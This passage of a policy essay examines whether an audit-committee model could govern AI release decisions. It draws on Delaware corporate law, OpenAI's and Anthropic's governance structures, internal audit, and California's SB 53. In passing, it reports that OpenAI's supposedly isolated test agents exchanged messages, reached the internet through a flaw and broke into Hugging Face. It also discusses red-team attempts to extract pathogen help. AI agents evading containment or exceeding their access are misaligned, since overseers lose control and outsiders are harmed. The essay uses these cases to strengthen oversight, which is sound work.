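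Boeing delivered 528 aircraft in 2023, and no board committee could have examined the bolts on each. The directors could have asked how often records of this kind were missing, but only if they knew it was a problem. Congress had required an expert panel after the crashes, and in February 2024 the panel reported a disconnect between Boeing's senior managers and its other employees on safety culture. If senior managers didn't know what was happening in the factory, the directors were unlikely to learn it from them. On 27 June, OpenAI's on-call staff made a similarly low-level decision to let the test continue.

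Boeing's case shows that a company can have a safety committee for years and still make a dangerous mistake that its directors know nothing about. One accident can't show that the committee was useless, because it may have prevented others, and nobody can observe what would have happened without it. The committee could also have improved aircraft design, since the earlier crashes involved a design flaw, and still missed manufacturing errors like the one with the door plug.

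Boeing's directors also had the support of a regulator. The Federal Aviation Administration grounded 171 aircraft the day after the accident and later limited production of the 737 MAX to 38 a month. It could do this because Boeing needs its approval to build and deliver aircraft. No American agency has to approve an AI model before its developer trains or tests it, so at those stages stopping would depend on the company and whatever power its committee has.

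## Whose interests would the committee protect?

A committee with the power to stop a release still has to know whose losses to count. Company law largely settles this for an audit committee. Shareholders elect the directors and own whatever is left after the company has paid everyone else, and they read the accounts to find out what managers have done with their money. When the machine-tool maker's committee took the $40 million sale out of the accounts, it protected the shareholders, to whom its members already answered. A safety committee would often have to protect people who own no shares, at the shareholders' expense.

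### Why accurate accounts suit company law

Most large US companies are incorporated in Delaware, where directors owe duties of care and loyalty to the company and its shareholders. *Delaware Public Benefit Corporations* (2013), by the law firm Akin Gump, sums up the traditional duty as maximizing shareholder value.

Overseeing the accounts fits this duty well. Shareholders can't judge a company whose figures are false, and they can sue if the accounts mislead them. Accurate accounts don't benefit every shareholder every time. An investor who sold machine-tool shares in March, before the side letter came to light, got a higher price because of the false profit, and the buyer overpaid. But both were investors, and neither could know in advance whether the next error would help or hurt them. Lenders and suppliers also want accurate figures, so an audit committee seldom has to choose between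 investors and outsiders.

### A release that pays only for shareholders

Suppose a developer expects a new model to earn $3 billion in profit. Customers would gain $1 billion beyond what they pay. There is a 2 per cent chance that criminals will use the model to disable hospitals and power companies, causing $400 billion of damage, mostly to people who have never dealt with the developer. Many victims couldn't prove which model the criminals used or that the developer was at fault, so the developer would expect to pay for only $50 billion of this damage.

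| | Shareholders | Everyone, including shareholders |
|---|---|---|
| Profit | +$3 billion | +$3 billion |
| Customers' extra benefit | 0 | +$1 billion |
| Average cost of an attack | −$1 billion (2% of $50 billion) | −$8 billion (2% of $400 billion) |
| Total | +$2 billion | −$4 billion |

Holding the model back would benefit shareholders only if the company expected to pay more than $150 billion after an attack. Shareholders can also benefit from holding back a model that society would want released. A model that helps design vaccines might be worth $5 billion to patients but earn the company only $100 million, so the fear of a $200 million lawsuit could be enough to stop its release.

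The law doesn't require directors to release the first model. Delaware courts rarely overrule an informed business decision by directors who have no conflict of interest, so a board could hold the model back and say it was protecting the company's reputation. But only shareholders can vote the directors out or sue them for neglecting their duties.

Some shareholders would lose from the release because they also own shares in other companies. A pension fund with 1 per cent of the developer would gain $20 million on average. If it also owned 1 per cent of every other listed company, and those companies bore half the damage, it would lose about $35 million on those shares after compensation. In *McRitchie v. Zuckerberg* (2024), a Meta shareholder argued that the company's directors should consider such losses. Delaware's Court of Chancery dismissed the case, holding that directors owe their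 duties to shareholders as investors in that company, not as owners of a wider portfolio.

### Independent of managers, but not of owners

Rule 10A-3 protects an audit committee mainly from management and doesn't stop its members from owning shares. A director with 9 per cent of a developer worth $1 trillion would have $90 billion at stake and could still be under the rule's 10 per cent limit.

Owning a moderate number of shares may even help a director serve on an audit committee, because the director then loses money when false accounts come to light. On a safety committee, the same shareholding could distort the director's decision about whether to approve a release. If a release would raise the share price by 4 per cent, a director with $5 million in shares would gain $200,000 by approving it. That director might want the same outcome as the chief executive even without any ties to them.

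OpenAI's independence test has a similar focus. Under its memorandum with the California Attorney General, most directors of the business must be independent, meaning they are not employees or managers and have no relationship that could compromise their judgement. The board itself decides which relationships could do that. Not For Private Gain points out that two directors appointed in 2026, David Vélez and Robin Vince, run companies that are significant OpenAI customers. A customer may want the new model soon as well as wanting it to be safe.

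### What a public benefit corporation changes

OpenAI's business and Anthropic are public benefit corporations, a legal form that Delaware introduced in 2013. Such a company is for-profit but names at least one public benefit in its certificate of incorporation. Alphabet (Google's parent company), Meta and Nvidia are ordinary corporations.

Delaware's *Public Benefit Corporations* statute requires directors to balance the stockholders' financial interests, the best interests of people the company's conduct materially affects, and the named public benefit. In the example, directors could therefore count the whole $8 billion of average harm and hold the model back, without having to justify the decision as good for the share price.

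The directors could also release the model. The statute assigns no weights to the three interests, and directors meet their duty if their decision was informed, disinterested and "not such that no person of ordinary, sound judgment would approve". A board that studied the risk and concluded that the model's benefits justified it would probably meet that standard. Owning shares does not by itself give a director a conflict of interest in this balancing. Unless the certificate of incorporation provides otherwise, directors without a conflict who fail to strike the balance have not acted in bad faith or disloyally, which protects them from most personal liability.

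The hospitals in the example couldn't enforce the balance, because under the statute directors owe outsiders no duty on account of the public benefit. The hospitals could still sue the company under ordinary injury law after an attack. Only stockholders with a minimum holding can sue over the balance, whereas Open Casebook notes that Delaware's general rule for stockholders suing on a company's behalf requires no minimum.

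That minimum depends on whether the company is listed. At a private company, the stockholders who sue must together own at least 2 per cent of the shares, which would cost $20 billion at a company worth $1 trillion. At a listed company, they need 2 per cent or $2 million worth of shares, whichever is less. A pension fund or a group of worried small investors could own $2 million worth. A listing would therefore make it much easier to bring a case, though the lenient test would still make it hard to win.

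The company must also report to its stockholders at least every two years on how it has promoted the public benefit and the interests of the people it affects. The board chooses the objectives and the measures of success. The company doesn't have to publish the report or have anyone outside check it unless its certificate or bylaws require this.

### What OpenAI's directors may weigh

OpenAI's terms are stricter. According to the memorandum, its certificate of incorporation requires the directors of the business to consider only the mission on safety and security issues, not "the pecuniary interests of stockholders or any other interest". The clause relies on section 141(a) of Delaware's corporation law, which allows a certificate to change how the board manages the company. Delaware News (2025) lists the same term among the conditions that Delaware's attorney general set for the restructuring.

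OpenAI's mission is to ensure that artificial general intelligence, roughly AI as capable as people across most work, benefits all of humanity. In the example, its directors would leave out the $3 billion profit and compare the customers' $1 billion gain with the public's $8 billion average harm, so they should hold the model back. If the chance of an attack were 0.1 per cent instead of 2 per cent, the average harm would be $0.4 billion and they could release it. The clause forbids them to trade safety for profit, but it doesn't require them to avoid all risk.

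Money can still influence the decision through the mission. A director might argue that profits pay for research that benefits humanity, or that a less careful rival will take the lead if OpenAI waits. The OpenAI Foundation also has a stake in the business worth nearly $200 billion, according to Not For Private Gain. If a release raised the company's value by 1 per cent, the foundation would have about $2 billion more for charity. Read literally, the clause excludes this gain because the foundation is a stockholder, but directors who care about curing diseases might find it hard to ignore. The foundation will also receive extra shares if the share value rises at least tenfold within 15 years. Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025) warns that this could favour speed over caution.

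The clause covers only "safety and security issues", and OpenAI hasn't published how it interprets the phrase. It must cover stopping a release because of a weapons risk, but it is less clear whether it covers the date of a launch, the budget for monitoring, or lobbying against a safety law. If management classes a decision as commercial, the directors go back to the ordinary balance of interests.

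Nearly all of these directors also sit on the foundation's board. They owe their loyalty to the mission in some meetings and have to weigh stockholders' interests in others. The memorandum requires annual training on the difference. Training can explain which duty applies, but a director who has approved a sales target may still have it in mind at a later meeting where the duty is to the mission.

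Shareholders can put some pressure on these directors. OpenAI's *Our structure* explains that the foundation appoints every director of the business and can replace them at any time. Other shareholders can also vote to remove directors, but removal takes a two-thirds majority and is limited to a third of the board in any 12 months. Fortune (2026) reports that the foundation holds 26 per cent of the shares and Microsoft 27 per cent. If each share carries one vote and the foundation opposed a removal, about 90 per cent of the remaining votes would have to favour it, so Microsoft could block it. Shareholders are therefore fairly unlikely to remove a director against the foundation's wishes, and the foundation would still choose the replacement.

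OpenAI's arrangement has one clear advantage over the statute, which is that a public official can enforce it. The attorneys general supervise the foundation as a charity and can act if its directors put commercial interests ahead of the mission. California also gets 21 days' notice before the foundation agrees to change the mission of the business. Fortune reports that OpenAI revised the mission statement on its tax forms six times in nine filings and eventually removed every reference to safety. That change is concerning, although it doesn't alter the legal duty, which refers to the mission in the certificate.

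A breach would be hard to prove, because it depends on what the directors considered. Not For Private Gain rates OpenAI "potentially noncompliant" with the clause, citing the Hugging Face break-in and other incidents. These incidents are evidence of poor safety work, but carelessness can cause that as well as greed. Minutes showing that directors had discussed lost revenue before resuming a dangerous test would be much stronger evidence of a breach.

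Robert Weissman, a critic of the restructuring, told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) that the foundation's control was "illusory" because it had never imposed its values on the business. Kolter's later testimony about two requested delays weakens that claim but doesn't refute it, because nobody outside the company knows how much the delays hurt the business.

### Anthropic's trust and its founders

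Anthropic has changed who chooses its directors. The five trustees of its Long-Term Benefit Trust vote a single special share that pays no dividends and that they can't sell. They gain nothing if Anthropic's share price rises, so they are independent of shareholders in a way that Rule 10A-3 doesn't require.

Their control has limits, according to HeadTopics' *Anthropic IPO Filings Detail Governance Structure and Public Benefit Trust*, which describes the filings for the company's planned public share sale. The trust elects three of the seven directors. Other shareholders elect three more, and the founders hold 51 per cent of those votes. The trust nominates the seventh director, but can't appoint or remove that person without the consent of a board committee that the founders are expected to control.

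If the trust's three directors wanted to delay a model and the three elected by shareholders wanted to release it, the seventh director would decide. That person would have to be acceptable to both the trust and the founders, so the trust can elect a majority of the board only with the founders' cooperation. According to thezvi's *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, the founders and employees together can overrule the trust, which will gain control once enough founders leave.

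Public shareholders would have no say in how Anthropic is run, which the Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic says its goal is to help humanity* (2026) criticizes. This is a defect in ordinary corporate governance, but it may help on safety, since angry investors couldn't replace a board that delayed a profitable model. The founders could still want the profit. Their promise to give away 80 per cent of their wealth weakens that motive but doesn't remove it, because they may want more money to give.

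The trust also doesn't decide on releases. It chooses directors, who must balance the public's interests with the stockholders', like any directors of a public benefit corporation. Anthropic has not published an equivalent of OpenAI's rule that profit doesn't count on safety issues. Stavros Gadinis, a law professor at Berkeley, told HeadTopics that the trust can hold the company accountable on safety only up to a point. Caputo cites similar doubts from Roberto Tallarita of Harvard Law School about whether structures like these can restrain the profit motive.

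The two companies have each addressed half of the problem. OpenAI restricts what its directors may consider, but almost all of them also run the business. Anthropic gives people with no financial stake a large part in choosing directors, but those directors are free to consider profit. A stronger arrangement would combine OpenAI's restriction with Anthropic's way of choosing directors.

### When safety pays

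A committee that served only shareholders would still prevent a lot of harm, because disasters are expensive. The 737 MAX crashes cost Boeing more than $20 billion. Anthropic's customers lost access to Fable 5 for 19 days because of a weakness in its safeguards. A company that loses its customers' trust, or leads the government to restrict its products, hurts its owners as well as the public.

Delaware courts have turned this common interest into a legal duty. In 2015, listeria in Blue Bell's ice cream killed three people. A shareholder sued the directors, and in 2019 the state's Supreme Court let the case go ahead because the board appeared to have no system of its own for monitoring food safety. Boeing's shareholders brought a similar case, alleging among other things that the audit committee, which handled risk, had focused on financial matters rather than aircraft safety. The directors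 settled for $237.5 million in 2021. Their insurers paid the money to Boeing because the legal claim belonged to the company. The families of the crash victims had to pursue their own claims.

The duty is also fairly easy to meet. Directors are liable only if they made no good-faith effort to set up a monitoring system, or knowingly ignored its warnings. The duty therefore gives a frontier developer a good reason to create a safety committee and read its reports, but gives the committee much less reason to stop a release that is profitable and lawful but dangerous to other people.

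Fan and Nguyen defend their mandatory committee by relying on the common interest. They say it would make safety a priority "for the benefit of the shareholders", and they want it to follow AI's risks and benefits "to the corporation". They wait until the article's last sentence to say they hope it will also safeguard humanity's interests. Their approach would be easier to add to existing company law, and it would catch the many failures that hurt everyone. But in the example, a committee that looked only at risks to the corporation would count $1 billion of average harm instead of $8 billion, and recommend the release.

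### Harms that never reach the share price

Shavell's point about companies that can't pay applies to their owners too. If a developer is worth $1 trillion, its shareholders lose the same amount whether it causes $1 trillion of damage or $16 trillion, so their interests give the committee no reason to work harder to prevent the larger disaster. In its filing, Anthropic warns investors of "catastrophic or existential risks", and CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks* reports that the company also says it could face lawsuits over harm from its models and that its insurance may be inadequate. Shareholders would suffer in such a catastrophe like everyone else, but directors' duties protect them as owners of the company.

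Small losses spread across many people can also leave the company's share price unchanged. If fraudsters using a model add $30 a year to the insurance premiums of 100 million households, the total is $3 billion a year. Few households would notice, none would sue over $30, and nobody could easily show how much of the fraud depended on that model. A regulator could add up the losses and act, but a committee watching for threats to the company might never discuss them.

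Harm that appears years later also matters less to investors. A $10 billion loss in 15 years is worth about $2.4 billion today to an investor who expects a 10 per cent annual return, and about $6.4 billion to a government that discounts the future at 3 per cent. Many of today's investors and executives will have sold their shares by then. If buyers foresee the loss, the share price will fall now and today's shareholders will bear some of it. But when the danger is new and disputed, they may sell at a price that doesn't reflect it, and leave later shareholders and the public to bear the harm.

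## Which features of the audit committee still work for AI?

An audit committee can rely on four things that a safety committee mostly lacks: agreed standards, an inspected audit profession, errors that the company can correct later, and shareholders whose interests align with the committee's job. A feature of the audit committee that needs none of these should work much the same at an AI developer, but the more a feature depends on them, the more the developer would have to change it.

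The table applies this test to nine features. The ratings and suggested changes are inferences from the evidence on those four conditions, not study findings or legal requirements.

| Feature | What it depends on most | Rating for AI | Change needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent members | Shareholder interest | Works if altered | Restrict shareholdings as well as fees and jobs |
| Expert members | Agreed standards | Works if altered | Redefine expertise and accept a mixed group |
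| Power to hire, pay and dismiss the auditor | An inspected profession | Works if altered | Give the committee control over the auditor's access |
| Advance approval of the auditor's other work | None of the four | Works unchanged | None |
| Complaints channel | Correctable errors | Works if altered | Include contractors and outside testers, and pass on urgent reports at once |
| Own advisers and budget | None of the four | Works unchanged | None |
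| Direct line from internal audit | Correctable errors | Works if altered | Add technical skills and much faster checks |
| Management's signed certification | Agreed standards | Works if altered | Certify specific facts instead of overall safety |
| Auditor's opinion on controls | Agreed standards and an inspected profession | Fails as an overall opinion | Report on named controls instead |

### The two features that need no change

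Directors can approve or refuse an evaluator's other contracts with the developer without knowing how dangerous a model is. Suppose an evaluator charges $2 million for testing and also wants to sell the developer a $10 million monitoring system. The directors only need to see that the larger contract would make the evaluator reluctant to upset management. Ties that aren't sales, such as joint research, would need their own disclosure rules.

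The power to hire advisers at the company's expense also carries over. A safety committee could hire a virologist to read an evaluation, or a lawyer to draft the evaluator's contract, and management couldn't refuse to pay. This may matter more for AI than for accounts, because part-time directors are less likely to understand the evidence without help.

### Who could sit on the committee?

The audit committee's independence rule restricts the fees and jobs directors can take from the company but lets them own its shares, and a shareholder may gain from a release that endangers other people. Members of a safety committee should therefore hold no shares or options in the developer and should receive a fixed cash payment. They shouldn't own shares in a rival either, since they could then profit from delaying a release.

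Expertise is harder to define. Under the SEC's definition, a financial expert understands GAAP and internal controls and can judge how a company applies GAAP to its estimates. The expert also has experience with accounts, which can come from supervising the people who prepare them, and knows what an audit committee is for. Much of this is knowledge of an agreed standard that has no equivalent in AI safety. A substitute might require an expert director to be able to:

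- explain what an evaluation does and doesn't show, including how hard the testers tried to draw out a dangerous ability;
- follow how the developer trains, monitors and secures its models well enough to notice a missing safeguard;
- draw on experience of running or inspecting systems whose failure could kill people;
- question managers without trying to do their jobs.

Fan and Nguyen would require three independent directors, all of them AI safety experts from universities, AI labs or private companies. They suggest that the venture capital industry's trade association publish a list of willing candidates. The six companies that signed the Accord would probably need 18 different people, because US antitrust law restricts anyone from serving on the boards of two competitors.

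The number of qualified people without a conflict of interest is uncertain. As an invented example, suppose 1,000 people are qualified. If 600 work for a developer, 150 still own shares from a former job and 100 depend on developers for research money, computing or contracts, only 150 remain. If one in five of those would accept a seat, there would be 30 candidates for 18 places, and governments and evaluators would be trying to recruit the same people. If the pool were that small, requiring three experts could tempt companies to overlook conflicts.

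A mixed committee seems more realistic. Two technical experts could challenge each other, and a third member could come from a field such as aviation safety. With only one expert, the other directors would struggle to tell when that person was wrong.

### An auditor who needs access more than money

An audit committee has influence over its auditor because it sets the fee and can dismiss the firm. Both powers are weaker with AI evaluators. METR takes no payment for its assessments, and a committee that dismissed one of the few qualified groups might struggle to replace it. No inspector publishes results that would help directors compare evaluators.

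Evaluators most need a developer to give them access to its models, records and staff, and management usually decides whether they get it, as in Transluce's pilot at OpenAI. A stronger version of the audit committee's power would let the committee decide requests for access from the start. Management would then have to persuade the committee that a document was too sensitive to share, instead of withholding it.

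### What internal auditors could check

Internal auditors are employees who check how a company manages its risks and report to the board, so that senior managers can't edit their findings. According to *AGI labs need an internal audit function* (Schuett, 2023), the chief risk officer tells the board how large a risk is, and the head of internal audit tells it how far to trust that estimate.

In 2023 Schuett found no public sign that OpenAI, Google DeepMind or Anthropic had an internal audit team. The companies that signed the Accord have now promised an internal team that reports to the board committee, but that team must also ensure that problems get fixed. If its members design a fix, someone else should judge whether it works.

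Gomez, Buick and colleagues (2025), in *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function*, divide the possible work into three levels:

| Level | What the auditors would check | Cost and disruption | How soon findings go out of date |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model | Whether dangerous-capability tests and safety classifiers are reliable | High | Soon, because attackers keep finding new methods |
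| The systems around it | Access controls, logs, monitoring and incident response | Medium | Later, because these systems change more slowly |
| Governance | Who can approve a release, and what information they receive | Low | Latest, because decision rules seldom change |

Governance audits are the cheapest, but used alone they can mislead directors. Gomez and colleagues cite the credit agency Equifax, which had a risk register and written procedures in 2017 but failed to patch known security flaws that attackers then exploited.

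Much of the audit work doesn't require agreement on how much risk is acceptable. Gomez and colleagues suggest checking that the released model is identical to the tested one, and searching board minutes for releases that went ahead despite unresolved safety concerns. Auditors could also look for any occasion when the safety framework stopped or changed a decision. If they found none in several years, the directors should ask whether anyone uses the framework. Schuett suggests asking an engineer to break a rule to see whether anybody notices.

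Some useful findings would be mundane. In a sample report by Gomez and colleagues, a company's normal retention rules had deleted the records of an incident before anyone could investigate. A committee could have this retention problem fixed without settling any of the harder questions about AI risk.

The team would probably have to be larger than Schuett first proposed. He suggests starting with two full-time auditors and a head, and growing to three to five auditors within two years. Gomez and colleagues' sample plan allows 100 days to audit tests of hacking ability, 100 for safety classifiers and 80 for incident response. If these are days of staff time and an auditor works about 220 days a year, the three audits would take up nearly two-thirds of the two auditors' time in a year.

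Finding the right people may be harder than paying them. Schuett doubts that any candidate for the top job has all the necessary qualities. He recommends hiring both experienced auditors, who would learn about AI, and AI governance specialists, who would learn auditing. Gomez and colleagues favour a head who is an employee and can bring in outside specialists. The company could show its most sensitive material only to employees, or let outsiders examine it on isolated computers that prevent copying.

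Internal audit would also have to become faster. Other industries typically audit high-risk areas once a year. Gomez and colleagues consider this suitable for governance and fairly stable systems, but recommend automated checks for controls that change quickly. Even unscheduled "rapid" reviews take six to eight weeks. OpenAI had about six and a half weeks between the first warning in late May and the break-in at Hugging Face, so a review that began immediately might not have finished in time.

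The evidence that internal audit would make AI safer is thin. In a survey that Schuett cites, 86 per cent of 51 experts agreed that leading AI labs should have an internal audit team, but the survey only measures opinion. Studies in other industries associate internal audit with stronger controls and better fraud prevention. Schuett acknowledges that these benefits are not the ones he hopes for at AI labs, and that they might not carry over to them.

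### How California protects staff who report dangers

Internal auditors may miss something that an engineer sees every day. California's SB 53, which protects some of those engineers, took effect on 1 January 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Worker protection regulation in Act on frontier artificial intelligence models*. A large developer must give certain employees an anonymous internal channel for reporting catastrophic risks. Anyone who makes a report must get monthly updates, and officers and directors receive a quarterly summary (Greenberg Traurig, *California Expands Whistleblower Retaliation Protections for Employees in the AI Sector*, 2025). Luskin (2025), in *California's New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections*, credits the law with providing a secure channel and requiring companies to post employees' rights in the workplace.

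SB 53's whistleblower protection depends on who is reporting and what they report. *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53*, from the Institute for Law & AI, explains that any employee is protected when reporting a suspected breach of the law to the authorities, such as a company ignoring its own safety framework. If a danger breaks no law, only "covered" employees are protected. These are the employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents, and it isn't clear whether that means most of a company's safety and security staff or only a few. SB 53 doesn't protect contractors and outside evaluators, although developers use both to test models.

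The danger must also meet the law's definition of catastrophic risk, which requires more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion of damage. The definition covers a cyberattack that a model carries out without meaningful human oversight, but it excludes some dangers regardless of their scale, such as a cyberattack that a model carries out under a criminal's direction.

Suppose an OpenAI employee had wanted to report the agents' message board on 26 May. She might have struggled to show reasonable cause to believe that it endangered 50 people, even though SB 53 lists a model that evades its developer's control as a possible catastrophic risk. She could still have used the anonymous channel, which requires only good faith. But if her name had leaked, she might have had no retaliation claim under SB 53. And a quarterly summary might not have reached the directors before the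 break-in began on 11 July.

When an employee sues over retaliation, SB 53 reverses the burden of proof, so the company has to justify its actions. CalMatters notes that an employee who wins can also recover legal fees. But the state can fine a company only up to $10,000 for retaliation, compared with up to $1 million for other breaches of the law. The Institute for Law & AI doubts that a $10,000 fine would deter a company with more than $500 million in revenue.

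A developer's whistleblowing channel could go beyond what the law requires by accepting reports from contractors and evaluators about any serious safeguard failure, whether or not 50 lives were at risk. Urgent reports could go to the committee's chair the same day. Speed matters less in accounting, because a company can still correct its accounts months later. Schuett suggests internal audit as a contact for whistleblowers because it is independent of management but can keep dangerous information inside the company.

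### What an executive could truthfully sign today

The executives of a listed company certify that its accounts fairly present its finances, and that they have told the auditor and the audit committee about serious weaknesses in its controls. The certification about weaknesses would work fairly well for AI because it concerns what the executives know and whom they have told, whereas the one about the accounts relies on generally accepted accounting principles (GAAP).

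If the facts supported them, an executive at a frontier developer could sign statements like these now:

- The model we released is the version that the evaluators tested, apart from the changes listed here.
- We ran every test that our safety framework requires and gave the committee all the results.
- We have told the committee about every dispute with an evaluator and every serious safeguard failure that we know of.
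- We have reported every incident that the law requires us to report.

The same executive could not truthfully certify that the model can't help anyone build a weapon, or that it behaves the same way when nobody is testing it. She could certify that she believes these things, but her signature would not make up for weak tests.

California's *SB 53* already forbids developers to make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, unless the statement was made in good faith and was reasonable in the circumstances. The penalty falls on the company. Requiring personal certification would also give a named executive a reason to ask difficult questions before signing.

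At many listed companies, lower-level managers sign their own certificates first, so that the chief executive doesn't have to guess. If managers at OpenAI could have signed only after their teams had listed every unexplained breach they had seen, the warning from May might have reached the leaders who handled the July outage. But the lists could have become so long that nobody read them, so the committee would need to define which breaches were serious enough to include.

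### Why an overall opinion on controls fails

At larger listed companies, the auditor gives a single opinion on whether the controls over financial reporting are effective. If there is even one material weakness, the auditor must conclude that they are not. A weakness is material if there is a reasonable possibility that a material error in the accounts would get past the controls. The auditor can make this judgement because GAAP defines what counts as an error and investors' interests determine which errors matter.

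If only one of a developer's 30 safeguards is broken, an AI auditor can describe the fault but has no agreed basis for deciding whether it makes the whole system ineffective. Even if all 30 work as designed, a model could escape in a way that none of them covers. On 7 July, an auditor could have correctly reported that OpenAI had closed the gaps it knew about, but agents reached the internet through a different flaw the next day.

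Reports on named controls avoid the first problem, because the auditor says only whether each control worked on a given date. Accountants already produce similar reports, known as SOC 2, on how technology suppliers protect their customers' data. Desai describes a new service that combines SOC 2 with technical tests of AI agents, which the provider repeats every quarter. Its backers are the AICPA, the US accountants' professional body, and AIUC, a company that certifies AI agents. Quarterly tests suit AI better than annual ones, but even a day-old finding can be out of date, as happened in July.

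### A disputed test, one week before release

In a hypothetical case, a developer plans to release a model next Monday. An outside evaluator gave six specialists 40 hours each to get past the model's safeguards and obtain help with a dangerous pathogen. Two of them succeeded. Management replies that the evaluator tested an old version, and that six of the developer's own specialists all failed against the latest safeguards. The evaluator thinks those six weren't skilled enough.

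Neither test is conclusive. Management's result is encouraging but could be luck, because all six specialists would fail about 9 per cent of the time even if the new safeguards made no difference and each specialist still had a one in three chance of success.

A committee with only an audit committee's powers would hear the finding directly from the evaluator that week. It could question both sides, hire a third specialist to compare their methods, and stop management from replacing the evaluator. Since an audit committee settles disputes about reporting, it could also insist that the company publish both results.

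But the developer could still release the model on Monday. A company can't properly file accounts that its auditor won't approve, but no American law requires a developer to get an evaluator's approval before releasing a model. SB 53 does require the developer to publish a summary of its risk assessments by the time of release. If the developer left out the unfavourable result, the state might argue after the release that the summary was misleading, and management might answer that it had honestly and reasonably trusted its own test.

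Desai considers a similar dispute and lets the developer decide whether to do more tests, fix the problem or restrict the release. Three additional rules could give the committee a much larger role in that decision.

The committee and management could have agreed on release conditions before testing began. For example, six outside specialists would each spend 40 hours testing the exact version intended for release. If any of them obtained a complete answer, the company would fix the safeguards and repeat the test. If anyone disputed a result, a second outside team would test the model again. Neither existing test meets these conditions, because the evaluator may have used the wrong version and management used its own staff. Setting the conditions early means nobody has to choose the standard while worrying about Monday's launch, as with stopping rules in drug trials. But management could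 still ignore the conditions or rewrite them on Friday.

The committee could halt the release until the second team had finished testing. If that team was ready and already had access, its 40 hours of testing would take one working week. If it had to start from scratch, the delay could be much longer, since even a normal internal audit takes two to four weeks in Schuett's proposal. If the second team also failed to get past the safeguards, and the model would have earned $100 million during a one-week delay, management would say the committee had wasted that money. But if one specialist got past them, the committee would have stopped a release that management thought was safe. To prevent endless delays, the halt could expire after 30 days unless the directors renewed it and gave their reasons in writing. They could also allow a limited release to trusted customers in the meantime.

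**A duty to notify a public authority.** SB 53 requires developers to report critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if there is an imminent danger of death or serious injury. The disputed test has harmed nobody, so it probably doesn't count as an incident. In June 2026, President Trump ordered a voluntary system for government review of models before release, according to Crowell & Moring. A new duty would require the committee to notify a designated authority within a day whenever a model failed its release conditions or the full board overruled a halt. Government specialists could then compare the finding with results from other developers, and management would know it couldn't overrule the committee in private.

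Financial auditors have a narrow duty to make sure the regulator learns of certain illegal acts. If an auditor finds a serious illegal act that affects the accounts and the board fails to deal with it, the auditor must report this to the board. The company then has one business day to tell the SEC, and if it doesn't, the auditor must. A similar notice for AI would have to keep any dangerous technical details confidential. Companies may also choose less demanding tests to avoid sending notices. And unless the authority receiving the notice could block a release, the company could still release the model.

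### Would a familiar form create false confidence?

Investors and legislators are familiar with audit committees, so they may assume that a safety committee with similar features offers similar protection. Desai warns that customers might mistake a favourable report on a narrow question for approval of the whole system. Even in finance, people can trust the familiar form too much. An accounting professor and former dean of Stanford's business school chaired Enron's audit committee, and the company still collapsed.

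The Institute for Security and Technology (2026), commenting on OpenAI's blueprint for a federal AI framework, argues that requirements such as third-party audits and severe-risk evaluations depend on prerequisites that the blueprint doesn't state. If a law required audits before anyone had defined what the audits should establish, companies could obtain signed reports that reassured the public without showing much.

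Schuett acknowledges that internal audit could create a false sense of security, but he doubts that people at AI labs would rely on it too much. He may be right about lab staff, who know how uncertain the tests are. His answer is less convincing for outsiders, who may know only that an audit took place.

Access and reporting lines can be useful before the standards are ready. An employee who saw supposedly isolated agents exchanging messages could tell that something was wrong without an agreed risk threshold, but she needed to report it to someone who was independent of the managers running the tests and had the authority to question them. Regular access also lets auditors discover which definitions are missing, as it did in early financial audits. This argument is plausible, though nobody has yet shown that these features prevent serious AI incidents.

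The objection is mainly about what a company tells the public, and the reply is mainly about what its directors find out. A developer could therefore set up internal audit, a complaints channel and a budget for advisers now, while claiming much less in public. An evaluator's report could state on its first page what nobody had tested. For the disputed model, it might say that specialists each spent 40 hours seeking the model's help with one pathogen, and that the evaluator didn't test for other pathogens, cyberattacks or attempts to evade human control.
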